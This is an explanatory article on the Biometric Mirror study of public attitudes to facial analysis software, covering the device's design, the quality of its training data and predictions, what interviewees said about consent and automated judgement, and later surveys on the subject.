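# Biometric Mirror: the 2019 study of public opinion on facial analysis by Niels Wouters and colleagues

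## What Biometric Mirror was and how the study was run

Biometric Mirror was an interactive screen that researchers at the University of Melbourne put beside a campus library in July 2018. A camera photographed anyone who agreed to take part, and software rated their looks and character from that one photograph. A closing message then invited them to imagine an employer or the police acting on the ratings. The researchers knew the ratings were unreliable. They wanted to hear what people thought of this kind of software after being rated by it.

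The results appeared in June 2019 at Designing Interactive Systems, an academic conference on how people use technology. Niels Wouters led the project and wrote the paper with Frank Vetere, Ryan Kelly, Eduardo Velloso, Katrin Wolf, Joshua Newn, Zaher Joukhadar and Hasan Shahid Ferdous. All eight worked in the University of Melbourne's computing school, and Wolf also worked at Hamburg University of Applied Sciences. According to the university's *Biometric Mirror* page, the project was a collaboration between its Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces and Science Gallery Melbourne, and the wider team included the science fiction artist Lucy McRae.

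The paper by Wouters and colleagues appears under two subtitles. The subtitle is "Exploring Ethical Opinions" in Lancaster University's catalogue, but "Exploring Values and Attitudes" in the Hamburg record and the full text in Melbourne's repository. The authors, publication date and book number match, so these are the same work.

In *Biometric Mirror*, Wouters, Kelly and colleagues wanted to know how ordinary people believe facial analysis works and what they think of using its output to make decisions about them. They argued for asking the public because the software was beginning to inform decisions about health care, housing, finance and justice, but the people affected rarely had a chance to question it. Academics, companies and standards committees were writing ethical frameworks, and Wouters told Digital Trends, in *Judgmental A.I. mirror rates how trustworthy you are based on your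 looks*, that the discussion was "mostly led by ethicists, academics, and technologists".

Two arguments behind the study are in tension. One is that, in fairness, people whom a system judges should have a say in whether it gets used. The other is that the public does not understand the technology well enough for a balanced debate. If that is true, a survey would mostly collect guesses, while a device that first teaches people about the technology would collect opinions it had helped to form. The team chose the device and accepted this influence.

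The public may reach the same verdict as the experts. A later comparison, *AI-Competent Individuals and Laypeople Tend to Oppose Facial Analysis AI*, found that both groups tended to oppose the technology, and argued that the ethical views of both should inform how engineers design such systems. On that evidence, the fairness argument is the stronger of the two, since it holds whether or not laypeople disagree with specialists.

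### Terms

Facial analysis software infers characteristics such as age, mood or character from an image of a face, while facial recognition establishes whose face it is. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Policy Landscape, Terms, and Definitions* quotes similar definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which face analysis looks for attributes such as gender, age or emotion, and face recognition compares features with stored images to verify or identify a person. According to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), from Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, a recognition system extracts a person's distinct features into a biometric template, then compares it with others it already holds.

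Biometric Mirror did no such matching. It gave each visitor a session number and did not check who they were. Reporters often missed the difference. New Atlas, for example, ran the headline *Biometric Mirror starkly demonstrates how facial recognition systems amplify human bias*. The distinction matters for understanding people's objections, because someone can be content for a passport gate to check their identity and still not want a shop camera guessing at their temperament.

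Automated decision-making means letting a computer's output determine how a person is treated, for example in hiring or policing. From 10 December 2026, according to the OAIC, Australian organisations must state in their privacy policies when a program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The rule can therefore also cover software that only helps a human manager decide. Biometric Mirror described decisions that others might make about people, but made none itself.

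Wouters and colleagues call Biometric Mirror a provocative demonstrator, meaning a working device that lets people experience a technology and its problems but is not intended for real use. This differs from design fiction, in which a designer presents an imagined product and leaves the audience to wonder how much of it exists. Biometric Mirror had a working camera and software, and it displayed its list of 14 attributes for the person standing in front of it.

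### Four design requirements

Wouters and colleagues set four requirements before building the device. One, *realistic materiality*, was that it should look and behave like something a company or security department might install. They also ruled out having a hidden person play the part of the machine, a common shortcut in early prototyping. Another requirement, *natural interaction and environment*, was that people should come across the screen by chance, in a place where such cameras are typically installed, and be free to talk about it with friends and onlookers.

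*Embody concerns* is the most unusual of the four. The researchers objected that nobody can see how commercial facial analysis works or contest its conclusions, and they deliberately built both faults into their own device. Visitors got labels and numbers without reasons and had no way to correct them. Even so, the University of Melbourne's launch publicity, *Biometric Mirror highlights flaws in artificial intelligence*, quotes Wouters calling the project "a transparent demonstration of the potential consequences for individuals". It was transparent in that visitors could see every label and a possible consequence, though they could see none of the reasoning in between.

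The final requirement, *well-being*, was that the team protect people before, during and after a session and leave them in control of it. This conflicted with the requirement for realism, because surveillance cameras in shopping centres film people without their permission. The researchers gave up some realism and built consent into the machine.

### One visitor's session

From across the room, passers-by saw bold text on a colour gradient over a live black-and-white image of themselves and the space around them. The text was an invitation to see "what computers know about" them, with an explanation that they had to consent by raising a hand to continue. A Microsoft Kinect, a sensor that measures depth and can track body movement, detected the gesture.

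Once the visitor raised a hand, the picture zoomed in on that person. The screen changed from a colourful poster to plain white and blue text, like an old computer terminal, with the visitor's face on the left and messages on the right. The designers wanted it to look like the raw data layer that developers see but customers do not. A short briefing mentioned the growing popularity of facial analysis and encouraged the visitor to step closer. The screen then showed a request to take and analyse a photograph, and the visitor raised a hand again. The camera took a single picture and a session number appeared.

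The readout began with age and gender, shown three seconds apart. Each line had columns for the attribute, the value the software had assigned, and a confidence value. The confidence value is the software's own estimate of how likely its label is to be right, so a label with high confidence can still be wrong.

At this point the readout paused and the visitor had to consent again. If they did, 12 more lines appeared at the same three-second pace. One assigned a race from five options. The others covered emotion, kindness, happiness, commonness, responsibility, attractiveness, sociability, introversion, aggressiveness, weirdness and emotional stability. The researchers chose these 11 because they expected them to provoke a response and make people suspicious of the psychology behind them. The labels came from a model trained on strangers' ratings of photographs, so at best they described what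 other people might assume about a face.

Visitors then saw a speculative scenario. The team had written 12, and the software chose one based on the psychometric attribute with the highest confidence value. A visitor rated as aggressive was asked to consider "all data being shared with law enforcement", which could then follow their every movement. In the scenario for high introversion, recruitment agencies excluded the visitor from all management positions. In the one for high weirdness, the system prompted health professionals to offer counselling. Computerworld printed one message in full. The message described the visitor as looking 34 and attractive but very emotionally unstable. It continued "Imagine that I send this to your employer", and described the employer ruling them out for management. The team chose the word "imagine" so that nobody would think a real decision had been sent.

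The closing message depended on the label the software was most certain of, which was not necessarily the one the visitor found most hurtful or absurd. Two friends taking turns might get different scenarios, one involving the police and the other a counsellor. Wouters and colleagues do not report how often each scenario came up or which ones their interviewees had seen, so readers cannot tell how far an opinion about policing, for instance, came from a message about policing.

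A visitor could stop at any point by covering their eyes or walking away. Either action brought up a debriefing text that encouraged public debate, followed by instructions for removing the session's data. For a visitor who walked away, however, the text appeared behind them. The gestures also depended on the sensor reading the right person's body, and once a bystander made the stop gesture for someone else.

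### Fifty days beside a library

The screen stood in the Eastern Resource Centre on the university's Parkville campus, next to a library, a café and a research support office. The space was open to the public from 8am to 9pm. Wouters and Vetere (2018) gave the opening date as 24 July in *AI scans your data to assess your character but Biometric Mirror asks*. Fifty consecutive days from that date end on 11 September, the day before the start of the Science Gallery exhibition to which the device was due to move.

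In that time the system logged 798 interactions, or about 16 a day, excluding one session whose user asked the researchers to remove their data. People used the screen alone in 267 cases, in pairs in 270 and in groups of three or more in 261. The Kinect counted bystanders, but the software did not analyse them, because they had not consented.

Wouters and colleagues report that 653 users, or 81.70 per cent, completed the whole sequence. The percentage for 653 users should be 81.8, while 652 users would give the printed figure, so either the count or the percentage is probably off by one user. This doesn't affect the argument. The remaining 145 sessions ended early, 77 of them at the age step and 13 at the attractiveness step. Wouters and colleagues identify these as the main drop-off points.

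Those 77 people may not all have left out of vanity, since age was one of the first two lines to appear. Some may have disliked the software's guess, and others may have lost interest, been late for a lecture or seen enough once the analysis had started. The log recorded when each person stopped, but not why. The 13 who left at attractiveness are more suggestive, because they had already sat through several other judgements, but 13 people out of 798 is weak evidence for any claim.

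During the first 21 days, three researchers also spent a combined 51 hours on site, observing what people did and asking some of them for an interview. If the screen ran throughout the building's opening hours, they were there for at most about a fifth of that time. They interviewed 40 people, 17 of whom described themselves as women and 23 as men, for about six minutes each. They asked how accurate the analysis had seemed, what the interviewees thought of the ethics of Biometric Mirror and any similar systems they knew, and what they made of its openness and its speculative ending. The researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews.

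### How far the data reach

The figure of 798 refers to sessions, although Wouters and colleagues use "interactions" and "users" interchangeably. The number of separate visitors is unknown because people could use Biometric Mirror more than once. A reporter for New Atlas tried it twice, first with glasses and then without, and got two different readouts. Others must have repeated it too, particularly among friends.

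The count of 400 female and 398 male faces needs similar care because the software assigned the genders. It chose between two options for each face, and its other labels were often wrong. Only the interview figures are based on what people said about themselves.

The interviews have a different weakness. The researchers approached people after they had finished their session, so they missed everyone who looked at the attraction screen and kept walking. They probably also missed most of those who gave up early, since people who are walking away are hard to stop for an interview. These are the people most likely to have objected. At least three interviewees had come from outside the university after reading or hearing about the project, rather than finding the screen by chance. Much of that publicity had explained the device's purpose and that it was flawed, so any scepticism these visitors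 showed may have predated their session.

The study could not show how people's attitudes changed, because it had no questionnaire from before the session and no comparison group, only what people said in the minutes afterwards. At the launch, Wouters and Vetere had described the device as a research tool for understanding "how people's attitudes change as more of their data is revealed". When Wouters and colleagues write that the scenarios made users realise something, they are interpreting what people said. They may well be right, and several interviewees talked as if a thought had just struck them, but someone who already held the view would have sounded much the same.

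The three researchers also reached that reading informally, by pooling their notes, transcripts and observations and discussing them until they agreed. They report no coding scheme, meaning a fixed set of categories for sorting statements, and no measure of how far they agreed before the discussion. Researchers in the field often work this way, and it suits a study of the range of things people say, but it is poor at showing how common each one is. The paper often uses phrases such as "most users" and "several participants", rarely with a number. A quotation from an interviewee is useful evidence that one visitor to a Melbourne library held an opinion in 2018, but it gives little idea of how many Australians would share it.

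The study took place in a university building full of students and academics, who are younger or more educated than the general public and quite used to research projects. Wouters and colleagues call the choice of site a compromise made on ethical grounds. On campus they could get permission, observe and interview people conveniently, and step in at once if somebody became upset. They are convinced that people would have reacted more starkly in a city centre or railway station. The compromise seems fair for a device that can tell strangers they are weird, but it means that a study about surveillance in public was run in an unusually sheltered setting.

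Wouters and colleagues expected complaints that the system recognised only two genders, but heard none. They suspected that the screen had put off the people most often hurt by surveillance and profiling because it resembled a real and harmful application, a likeness they had worked hard to achieve. They therefore did not take the lack of complaints as a sign that nobody minded.

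## How accurate the readouts were and whether visitors believed them

A readout could be accurate in three senses. It could match strangers' impressions of the visitor from a photograph, the visitor's actual character, or the visitor's own view of themselves. Matching the visitor's character would require the strangers to be right. If a man with a cold-looking face was kind and knew it, a readout that labelled him unkind would match strangers' impressions but not his character or his view of himself.

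In the University of Melbourne's launch publicity, Wouters said Biometric Mirror "only calculates the estimated public perception towards facial appearance", that is, how strangers would see a person. But most visitors compared the readout with what they knew about themselves.

### Learning from strangers' opinions

The ratings came from the 10k US Adult Faces Database, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assembled to study why people remember some faces and forget others. According to *Establishing a Database for Studying Human Face Photograph Memory* (Bainbridge, Isola and colleagues, 2012), the researchers generated about 25,000 random names from US census data, searched Google Images for each name and downloaded roughly ten photographs per search. They then deleted pictures of children, poor images and faces with hats or glasses. The software therefore had few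 if any faces in glasses to learn from, which may help explain why the New Atlas reporter got different readouts with and without glasses.

The *10k US Adult Faces Database* page lists 10,168 photographs, but only 2,222 of them have psychological ratings. According to Wouters and colleagues, 1,274 people rated an average of 26.24 photographs each, which makes about 33,400 assessments, or 15 per photograph. *Can you fix algorithmic bias?*, a later exhibition text from the Australian museum MOD., gives the number of people as "over 33,000", which is apparently the number of assessments. The number of photographs each person rated varied widely, with a standard deviation of 68.04. With that average, this is only possible if at least one person rated more than 200 photographs, so a few people's tastes counted for much more than others'.

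Wouters and colleagues say the scores run from 1 to 10. Two other teams that used the same ratings give a scale of 1 to 9, so the 10 is probably a mistake. It makes little difference, because Wouters and colleagues reduced the scores to low, average and high. Some attributes had too few photographs to support a finer scale. The paper does not give the cut-off points, but wherever they are, two faces with almost identical scores can fall into different groups.

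The team built the model with two Microsoft services. Azure Face detects faces and, at the time, also estimated age, gender and emotion. Custom Vision lets customers upload labelled pictures and train software to label new ones. Training adjusts the software until its labels for the example photographs come close to the ones people supplied. Nobody had asked the people in the photographs, or anyone who knew them, whether they were kind or responsible.

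### Was it "close to random"?

The team measured the errors using k-fold cross-validation. They divided the photographs into groups, trained the software on all but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Wouters and colleagues report a precision of 58.7 per cent and a recall of 53.3 per cent.

Precision is the share of the software's labels that agree with the raters. If the figure held for every label, the raters would have agreed with the software on about 59 of every 100 faces it labelled highly aggressive. Recall is the share of the raters' labels that the software also gave. The software would have identified about 53 of every 100 faces that the raters had scored as highly aggressive.

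The paper describes most of the predictions as "close to random", but it does not give enough information to support that. If the three levels were equally common, random guessing would agree with the raters 33 times in 100, well below the software's 59. But if 60 in every 100 faces were "average" on some attribute, software that labelled every face average would be right 60 times. Such an uneven mix is plausible, because the average of 15 people's scores tends to fall near the middle of the scale. Wouters and colleagues do not report the mix or separate results for each attribute.

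The comparison with chance also depends on how they combined the results. If they averaged the separate recall figures for low, average and high, random guessing would score 33 per cent whatever the mix of levels, and 53.3 per cent would be clearly better than chance. "Often wrong" is a safe description of the software, but "close to random" looks too harsh unless the levels were very uneven. MOD. is too generous in calling the algorithm "accurate and correct" about public perception, since about four labels in ten did not match the raters.

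### How far strangers agree with one another

No software could have matched the raters perfectly, because they disagreed among themselves. Song, Atalla and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to see people like people*, measured this disagreement on the same 2,222 photographs. They repeatedly split the 15 raters of each face into groups of seven and eight and calculated the correlation between the two groups' average scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 that they were unrelated. The researchers also trained their own software and compared its predictions with the average of all the raters' scores.

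| Attribute in the readout | Agreement between two groups of raters | Agreement between the software of Song and colleagues and the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sociability | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Kindness | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Attractiveness | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Aggressiveness | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Responsibility | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Emotional stability | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Weirdness | 0.52 | 0.56 |
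| Introversion | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Commonness | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Raters agreed well about who looked happy but hardly at all about who looked common. If Biometric Mirror rated a visitor high on commonness, another handful of raters might well have disagreed. The database treats "sociable" and "introverted" as opposites, but raters scored them separately and agreed much more about "sociable". Biometric Mirror showed both ratings, so a visitor could score high on both.

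The software in the table often matched the raters better than the raters matched one another. This can happen because an average of 15 opinions is steadier than an average of seven or eight. A correlation can't be compared directly with precision over three levels, but the result suggests that the photographs could have been used to build a better model than the one in the library.

Messer and Fausser (2019), in *Predicting Social Perception from Faces*, reached about 90 per cent accuracy for warmth and 80 per cent for competence with the same database. But they made the task much easier by keeping only the faces with the highest and lowest scores (fewer than 500 of the 2,222 for each trait), whereas most people who walk past a screen would score somewhere in between.

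General-purpose chatbots can now do something similar without special training. *ChatGPT's social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports on experiments by the psychologist Robin Kramer. Kramer showed ChatGPT 360 pairs of faces, each with one face that people had rated high on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness and one they had rated low. The chatbot's choice agreed with the human ratings in more than 85 per cent of pairs. When it scored 40 faces individually for attractiveness, the correlation with the human average was only about 0.52, so here too the extreme cases made the agreement look stronger.

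Kramer also looked for a halo effect, the tendency to credit attractive people with other good qualities. In 92.5 per cent of comparisons, ChatGPT picked the more attractive face on at least one of three traits (intelligence, sociability and confidence). Random choices would do the same 87.5 per cent of the time, so the result is weaker evidence of a halo effect than it appears.

In 2026, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Knowing You at First Glance*, tried to predict which of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types people assign to a face. Their model's top choice was correct for 26.39 per cent of the 216 people in the test, compared with about 6 per cent for random guessing. The photographs came from collections that include many celebrities, and the types came from votes on a website, so voters may have considered film roles or interviews as well as faces.

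All of this research concerns what other people think of a face, and the software has become better at predicting this since 2018. But *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* (2024) found that impressions of competence, trustworthiness and friendliness depended about as much on the individual viewer as on what viewers had in common, and impressions of dominance depended more on the individual viewer. Even a perfect prediction of the average impression would therefore often be a poor guide to how a particular employer or police officer would see a person.

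### Race and gender in the training data

In the database, 82.67 per cent of faces were labelled Caucasian, 9.95 per cent African, 3.24 per cent Hispanic, 3.06 per cent Asian and 1.08 per cent Middle Eastern. Wouters and colleagues do not say whether these are shares of all the photographs or only of the rated ones, but they match the 2,222 rated photographs exactly, as 1,837, 221, 72, 68 and 24 faces. The 24 Middle Eastern faces are very few examples for software to learn from. Software that labelled every face Caucasian would have been right about 83 per cent of this collection, but wrong about every Asian student who used the display.

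The race labels were also guesses, since raters determined the demographics of the people pictured, as Messer and Fausser note. The team used American categories in Australia, and none of the five options was for Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander people.

More photographs of under-represented groups would probably have improved the race labels, but they would not have removed any prejudice from the character ratings. If raters tended to see one group as more aggressive, software trained on a larger collection would reproduce that tendency more reliably. *Facing Identity* (Santo, 2024), a review of research on faces and identity, argues more broadly that people who call for more representative data assume that a face encodes a person's identity. Wouters and colleagues do not report how the character ratings or the errors differed between racial groups, so the size of the bias in Biometric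 Mirror is unknown.

Gender had only two options. The researchers knew this would misdescribe some people but kept the database's labels "in order to surface the harmful issues created by them". Much research and commercial software also treated gender as binary, so a demonstrator that fixed the problem would have misrepresented the industry.

This approach has a precedent. Santo recalls alllooksame.com, a website from the early 2000s that invited visitors to tell Chinese, Japanese and Korean people apart from photographs. Visitors found out how difficult this was and could discuss it on a message board. They were misjudging strangers, though, whereas Biometric Mirror's software misjudged the visitors themselves, often in front of friends.

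The objection that the device repeats the harm therefore has force. When a screen misgenders people, they experience it whatever the designers believe. Santo cites interviews by Foad Hamidi and colleagues in which transgender and non-binary people described how gender-recognition software could threaten their privacy and safety and add to their distress about gender. Wouters and colleagues recognised the danger. The device erased the session's information when a visitor walked away, and a printed sheet beside the screen gave contact details for the university's counselling service. But visitors could react to the gender label only after seeing it.

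The researchers' reason justifies showing people that such labels exist, but it is a weaker reason for applying them to passers-by without explanation. The screen displayed a website address that led to a page about each attribute, but visitors who didn't look it up couldn't know that the two-option gender label was a criticism of the industry and not an oversight.

Microsoft has since accepted part of the criticism. In 2022 it announced that Azure Face would stop offering general estimates of emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup, because customers could use them to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services. The features closed to new customers on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023. By May 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed emotion and gender as retired but the other five as "limited", which means customers with a responsible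 use can ask for them. Microsoft's changes don't prevent anyone from training their own software on rated photographs, as Song and colleagues did without Azure.

### Are the strangers right?

Psychologists disagree about how much a face reveals. Song and colleagues write that social judgements of faces "rarely correspond to reality", except perhaps for attractiveness. *Men with high dark triad personality traits can accurately infer dark triad traits from other people's faces* (2024) cites studies in which people correctly predicted strangers' traits from photographs alone. The introduction to *The Observer's Lens* (2024) describes first impressions as often subjective but also cites research that found accurate judgement feasible. The two views are compatible if faces carry a little information about character and people read far too much into it.

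A large recent study gives an idea of how little a face reveals about personality. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) used photographs of 96,000 business school graduates to estimate five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They found that the estimates predicted the rank of a person's school, their pay and their career advancement.

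Their software had been trained by other researchers on photographs of people who had also completed a personality questionnaire about themselves, rather than on strangers' impressions, as Guenzel and colleagues explain in a 2025 draft. In tests, the correlation between the software's estimates and people's own answers ranged from 0.14 to 0.36. The estimates therefore account for between 2 and 13 per cent of the differences in people's answers, a share found by squaring the correlation. This measures how well a face predicts self-description, so it is evidence about actual character only so far as people describe themselves accurately.

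The career findings are harder to interpret. In the draft, Guenzel and colleagues ranked graduates by how favourable their estimated traits were for pay. The top fifth of men earned 8.4 per cent more in their first job than the bottom fifth, and the top fifth of women 11.8 per cent more. Adjusting for race, attractiveness, school and several other factors reduced the gaps to 4.3 and 4.7 per cent. A data company had estimated the pay figures from details such as employer, position and location. The draft also states that the vast majority of the variation in careers remained unexplained.

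If employers prefer certain faces, the same pattern would appear even if those faces were unrelated to character. Adjusting for race and attractiveness reduces this problem but does not remove it, because looks can influence employers in many other ways. Guenzel and colleagues suggest that genes and hormones might shape both face and personality, and that people may also develop the character others expect of them. They did not test which explanation is right. Gizmodo likened the work to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. The comparison is unfair as a description of the statistics, which do show a weak relationship across thousands of people, but it is a reasonable warning against using such an estimate to judge one applicant.

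### What visitors believed

Wouters and colleagues report that visitors, journalists and social media users regularly likened Biometric Mirror to phrenology or horoscopes. Most interviewees had little trust in the psychological labels, usually because the labels did not match their self-image. One man scored low on responsibility and rejected the result because "I've been a carer to my disabled brother" (P19). Another interviewee found it interesting that the readout "doesn't reflect the way we see ourselves" (P18).

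The carer had good reason to reject "irresponsible" as a description of his character. The software may still have succeeded at its actual task, which was to estimate other people's opinions, since strangers who knew nothing about his brother might well have thought the carer looked irresponsible. Nothing in the readout identified the label as that kind of estimate.

Visitors most often lost faith in the system when it clearly got their race wrong. This was reasonable, because race was one of the few lines they could check at once, and an error there gave them reason to doubt what the system said about their emotional stability. Software with a better mix of photographs would get race right more often, and visitors might then trust its character labels more, even though those labels would be no better founded.

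Some interviewees believed the readout. One was certain it was right because "computers are better than people at drawing such conclusions" (P03), although the computer had learned its conclusions from people. Wouters and colleagues saw this misunderstanding more widely and suggested public campaigns to explain how crowdsourced opinions are built into such software.

Interviewee P07 had a more sophisticated theory, that the system picked up small movements, such as eyes narrowing and lips curving when someone is happy. This was a good guess for happiness. Song and colleagues found that the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, predicted happiness ratings at least as well as their more complex software did. A smile in the photograph could therefore change the readout, which makes it a poor measure of a lasting trait.

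But the same person, P07, wavered over being called an introvert: "I don't think I'm an introvert at all. I mean, I am, it depends". Introversion is easy to doubt because most people can remember being quiet at some times and not at others. The carer could dispute his label by pointing to the years he had spent looking after his brother, but P07 had no similar evidence against theirs.

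## What visitors said about consent and decisions by machines

When the researchers asked interviewees where facial analysis was already in use, most could think only of policing and other security work. P01 supposed it was "probably mostly facial recognition", for finding people and looking up passport data. Most were comfortable with such uses because they thought public safety benefited, though P14 wanted the public to know about them.

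Wouters and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how widely organisations use facial analysis. But P01's passport example is facial recognition, not facial analysis. P15 worried about what might happen "if an immigration officer thinks I'm aggressive", which involves judging a traveller's character rather than checking a name.

At the end of each interview, the researchers explained that similar technology was also used in shops and recruitment and was "increasingly governing society in Chinese cities". They report that people expressed concern about profiling only after hearing this. The answers about where the technology was used came before the explanation, so they are fair evidence of what people knew. The concern is weaker evidence, because a researcher had just described the technology in unflattering terms to someone it had just labelled. A neutral description, or one that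 mentioned benefits, might have worried fewer people.

"Only then" is probably also too strong. The screen's closing messages had already mentioned employers and recruitment agencies. P14 and P28 recognised possible uses in human resources, but the paper doesn't say whether this was before or after the prompt.

Interviewees had little chance to know that shops used facial recognition. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, the hardware chain Bunnings used it in 62 stores for a period between 2018 and 2021. A tribunal later confirmed that Bunnings had not given customers proper notice. The consumer group CHOICE investigated Bunnings in 2022, and its *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* (2024) reports that the share of consumers who knew about such systems rose from 24 to 53 per cent in less than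 a year.

### Would accurate software answer the objections?

Interviewees had several reasons for not wanting a computer to judge people. Making the software accurate, so that its labels matched people's actual character, would resolve only some of these objections.

P04 imagined a system that "incorrectly identifies qualities someone doesn't have" and leaves them "at the mercy of AI". Accurate software would not make this error, but people would still be at its mercy if they could not contest what an employer or official concluded from an accurate label.

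P07 thought that nobody should keep a readout for ever, because it is "often just a snapshot". This objection applies even to an accurate label if the trait can change, since a label that was right on the day can be wrong ten years later. P05 worried that someone might breach the stored data. Accurate labels could make a breach worse, since a true label may do more damage than an obviously absurd one.

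P24 described a job offer that falls through because the software finds the applicant "too aggressive". One possible complaint is that the software is prejudiced against certain faces, which would be resolved if the software were accurate. Another is that employers should judge people by what they have done and not by their temperament, and this complaint would remain even if the software read temperament accurately.

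P02 said that someone with a "suspicious" face would worry about buying a pressure cooker, presumably because bombers have used them. If software could reliably tell who was dangerous, innocent shoppers would have less to fear, but only if they knew it was reliable and believed that the police thought so too. Until then, they might avoid legal purchases, and this harm could occur without anyone ever making a wrong decision about them.

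P39, who worked in welfare, thought some settings were too sensitive to leave any decision to a computer, because it has no room for the "subtleties that you get when you're speaking to someone". He said that people too are always in danger of falling back on profiling, and that "you've got to check yourself". His argument is that a caseworker can notice a first impression and correct it during a conversation. Even a correct score for emotional stability would not explain why a client had missed an appointment. Chatbots have since made his contrast between a computer and a conversation less clear, but Biometric Mirror and similar software still assess a person from one photograph, without any conversation.

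P26, by contrast, thought the software would be worth using if it was reliable, but otherwise "would just encourage prejudice". P26 has good reason to object for now, since photographs only weakly predict even how people describe their own personality. But P26 would have to accept the software if it improved enough, while P39 could still object.

All these people were reacting to a device that often misjudged its visitors. In *Through Their Eyes*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people in China about what vision-language models can infer from videos posted on social media. These models interpret pictures and answer questions about them in words, and many participants found them unsettlingly accurate. Fourteen said the models could work out places and activities, and 13 mentioned age and gender. One participant was "dumbfounded" when a model named the right street from a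 photograph of a pigeon.

The models' accuracy frightened these participants more than it reassured them. Eight feared that strangers could use the models to identify and harass them, and seven feared that companies or criminals would exploit what the models inferred. Participants also feared mistakes, and one worried that a model would label them a local Indian Buddhist because of a video filmed at Batu Caves. The sample is small and mostly students, and some participants suspected that a model had read location data attached to their files, so they may have overestimated its abilities. Still, their answers suggest that more accurate software would replace some of the Melbourne objections with new ones.

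### Asking permission

Visitors had to consent three times before Biometric Mirror showed the full readout. P18 liked being asked at "each step of the way". P01 felt safe because research ethics governed the study, which suggests trust in the university more than in the consent gestures. The briefing screen was deliberately vague, so people who raised a hand to consent did not know that the software was about to rate their weirdness. People making the same gesture in a shopping centre would know no more about what they were agreeing to, and no ethics committee would oversee the system.

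The requests made interviewees notice how rarely they are asked for consent to other cameras. P40 called Biometric Mirror ethical because it sought permission, whereas in public "you don't really consent to being surveilled". P11 said "the only way to opt-out is to not enter [a] shopping mall", and Wouters and colleagues add that this may be impossible in practice. An interviewee in a study by Zhang and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to P11's about online video: "not filming is very effective". Permanent security cameras also covered the space around the screen, and interviewees such as P32 realised that they could not tell what those cameras recorded or why.

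P11 proposed labels at doors and beside cameras, stating what data an organisation captures, how it processes them and why. P11 also suggested a mobile app that would let people review and amend their data. P19 wanted somebody present to explain the process.

A label at the door tells people what is happening but gives them no choice except to leave. The app would give them more control, but to let people correct a record, a shop has to keep it and know whose it is. A privacy-minded customer might like that even less than the original mistake. It is also unclear how anyone would correct a perceived trait, as they could their age, because people can hardly prove that strangers do not find them aggressive.

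The screen's consent procedure could mistake a bystander's gesture for one made by the person being analysed. On one occasion a bystander put her hand in front of another person's face, and the software registered this as the signal to stop. Wouters and colleagues call this "interaction hijacking". It was harmless, since the person only lost the rest of the session. The researchers worried more about the reverse case, in which a bystander raises a hand and the software registers it as the other person's consent. The screen would then display labels that this person had not agreed to see, perhaps in front of friends. Two thirds of sessions involved more than one person, so there were many opportunities for such a mistake, although the researchers report only one incident.

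Soon after the launch, Christine Henry posted a Twitter thread of 25 short fictional scenarios in which the stop gesture, covering the eyes, had become a general sign of refusing consent, called "wiping". In one, wiping becomes a habit when people enter a shop or turn a street corner. In another, a research group studies footage from outside gay bars and strip clubs and causes outrage by claiming that the way people wipe reveals whether they are gay.

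The difficulty in that second scenario is that a camera can obey a gesture only if it is already filming and software is already analysing the person's movements, so the refusal itself becomes data. Biometric Mirror had the same limitation, though it used the gesture only to end a session. A public gesture of refusal would work only if people could trust whoever ran the camera, and that trust is likely to be weakest among the people who most want to refuse.

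### Larger surveys

Later studies asked thousands of people similar questions without first rating their faces. In *What People Think AI Should Infer From Faces*, Engelmann, Ullstein and colleagues (2022) gave 3,745 workers on the online job platform Amazon Mechanical Turk a short story about a company that analysed either portraits to choose advertisements for social media users or application photographs to help choose whom to hire. Participants rated whether they agreed that each of eight inferences was acceptable, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), and explained each rating.

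The researchers also varied the wording of the question, asking whether an inference was "fair", "reasonable" or one of four other terms, with or without a dictionary definition. These changes made no significant difference to the answers, which suggests that people were not just reacting to a loaded word.

Participants rejected inferences about intelligence, trustworthiness, assertiveness and likability in both the advertising and hiring stories. For these four traits, 9,031 ratings expressed disagreement and 1,794 expressed agreement. Likability scored 5.04 for advertising and 5.16 for hiring, so the stakes made little difference. About three quarters of those who disagreed wrote some version of the same reason, that AI cannot tell such things from a face.

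The pattern was different for skin colour, which averaged 2.88 for advertising but 4.19 for hiring. Most people who accepted the inference thought software could read skin colour from a photograph. Among those who rejected it for hiring, 48 per cent said skin colour was irrelevant to the decision, 36 per cent said the inference would cause harm, and only 5 per cent said AI could not tell. Many people therefore had objections that more accurate software would not remove.

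Some participants, however, accepted a judgement because it would be useful. Among those who approved of the four character inferences in hiring, 55 per cent justified their approval by saying the inferences were relevant to the job. Engelmann and colleagues object that the purpose of a decision does not affect whether a face provides evidence for it. They are right, because an employer's need for likable staff does not make likability visible in a photograph.

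In *Attitudes Toward Facial Analysis AI*, Ullstein, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with 4,468 people in Argentina, Japan, Kenya and the United States. The samples were representative of each country by age and gender, unlike the earlier one. They again used stories about advertising and hiring, and the same scale, on which an average above 4 means that people tended to object.

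| Inference | Advertising | Hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Wearing glasses | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Emotional expression | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Skin colour | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Beauty | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Intelligence | 5.1 | 4.9 |

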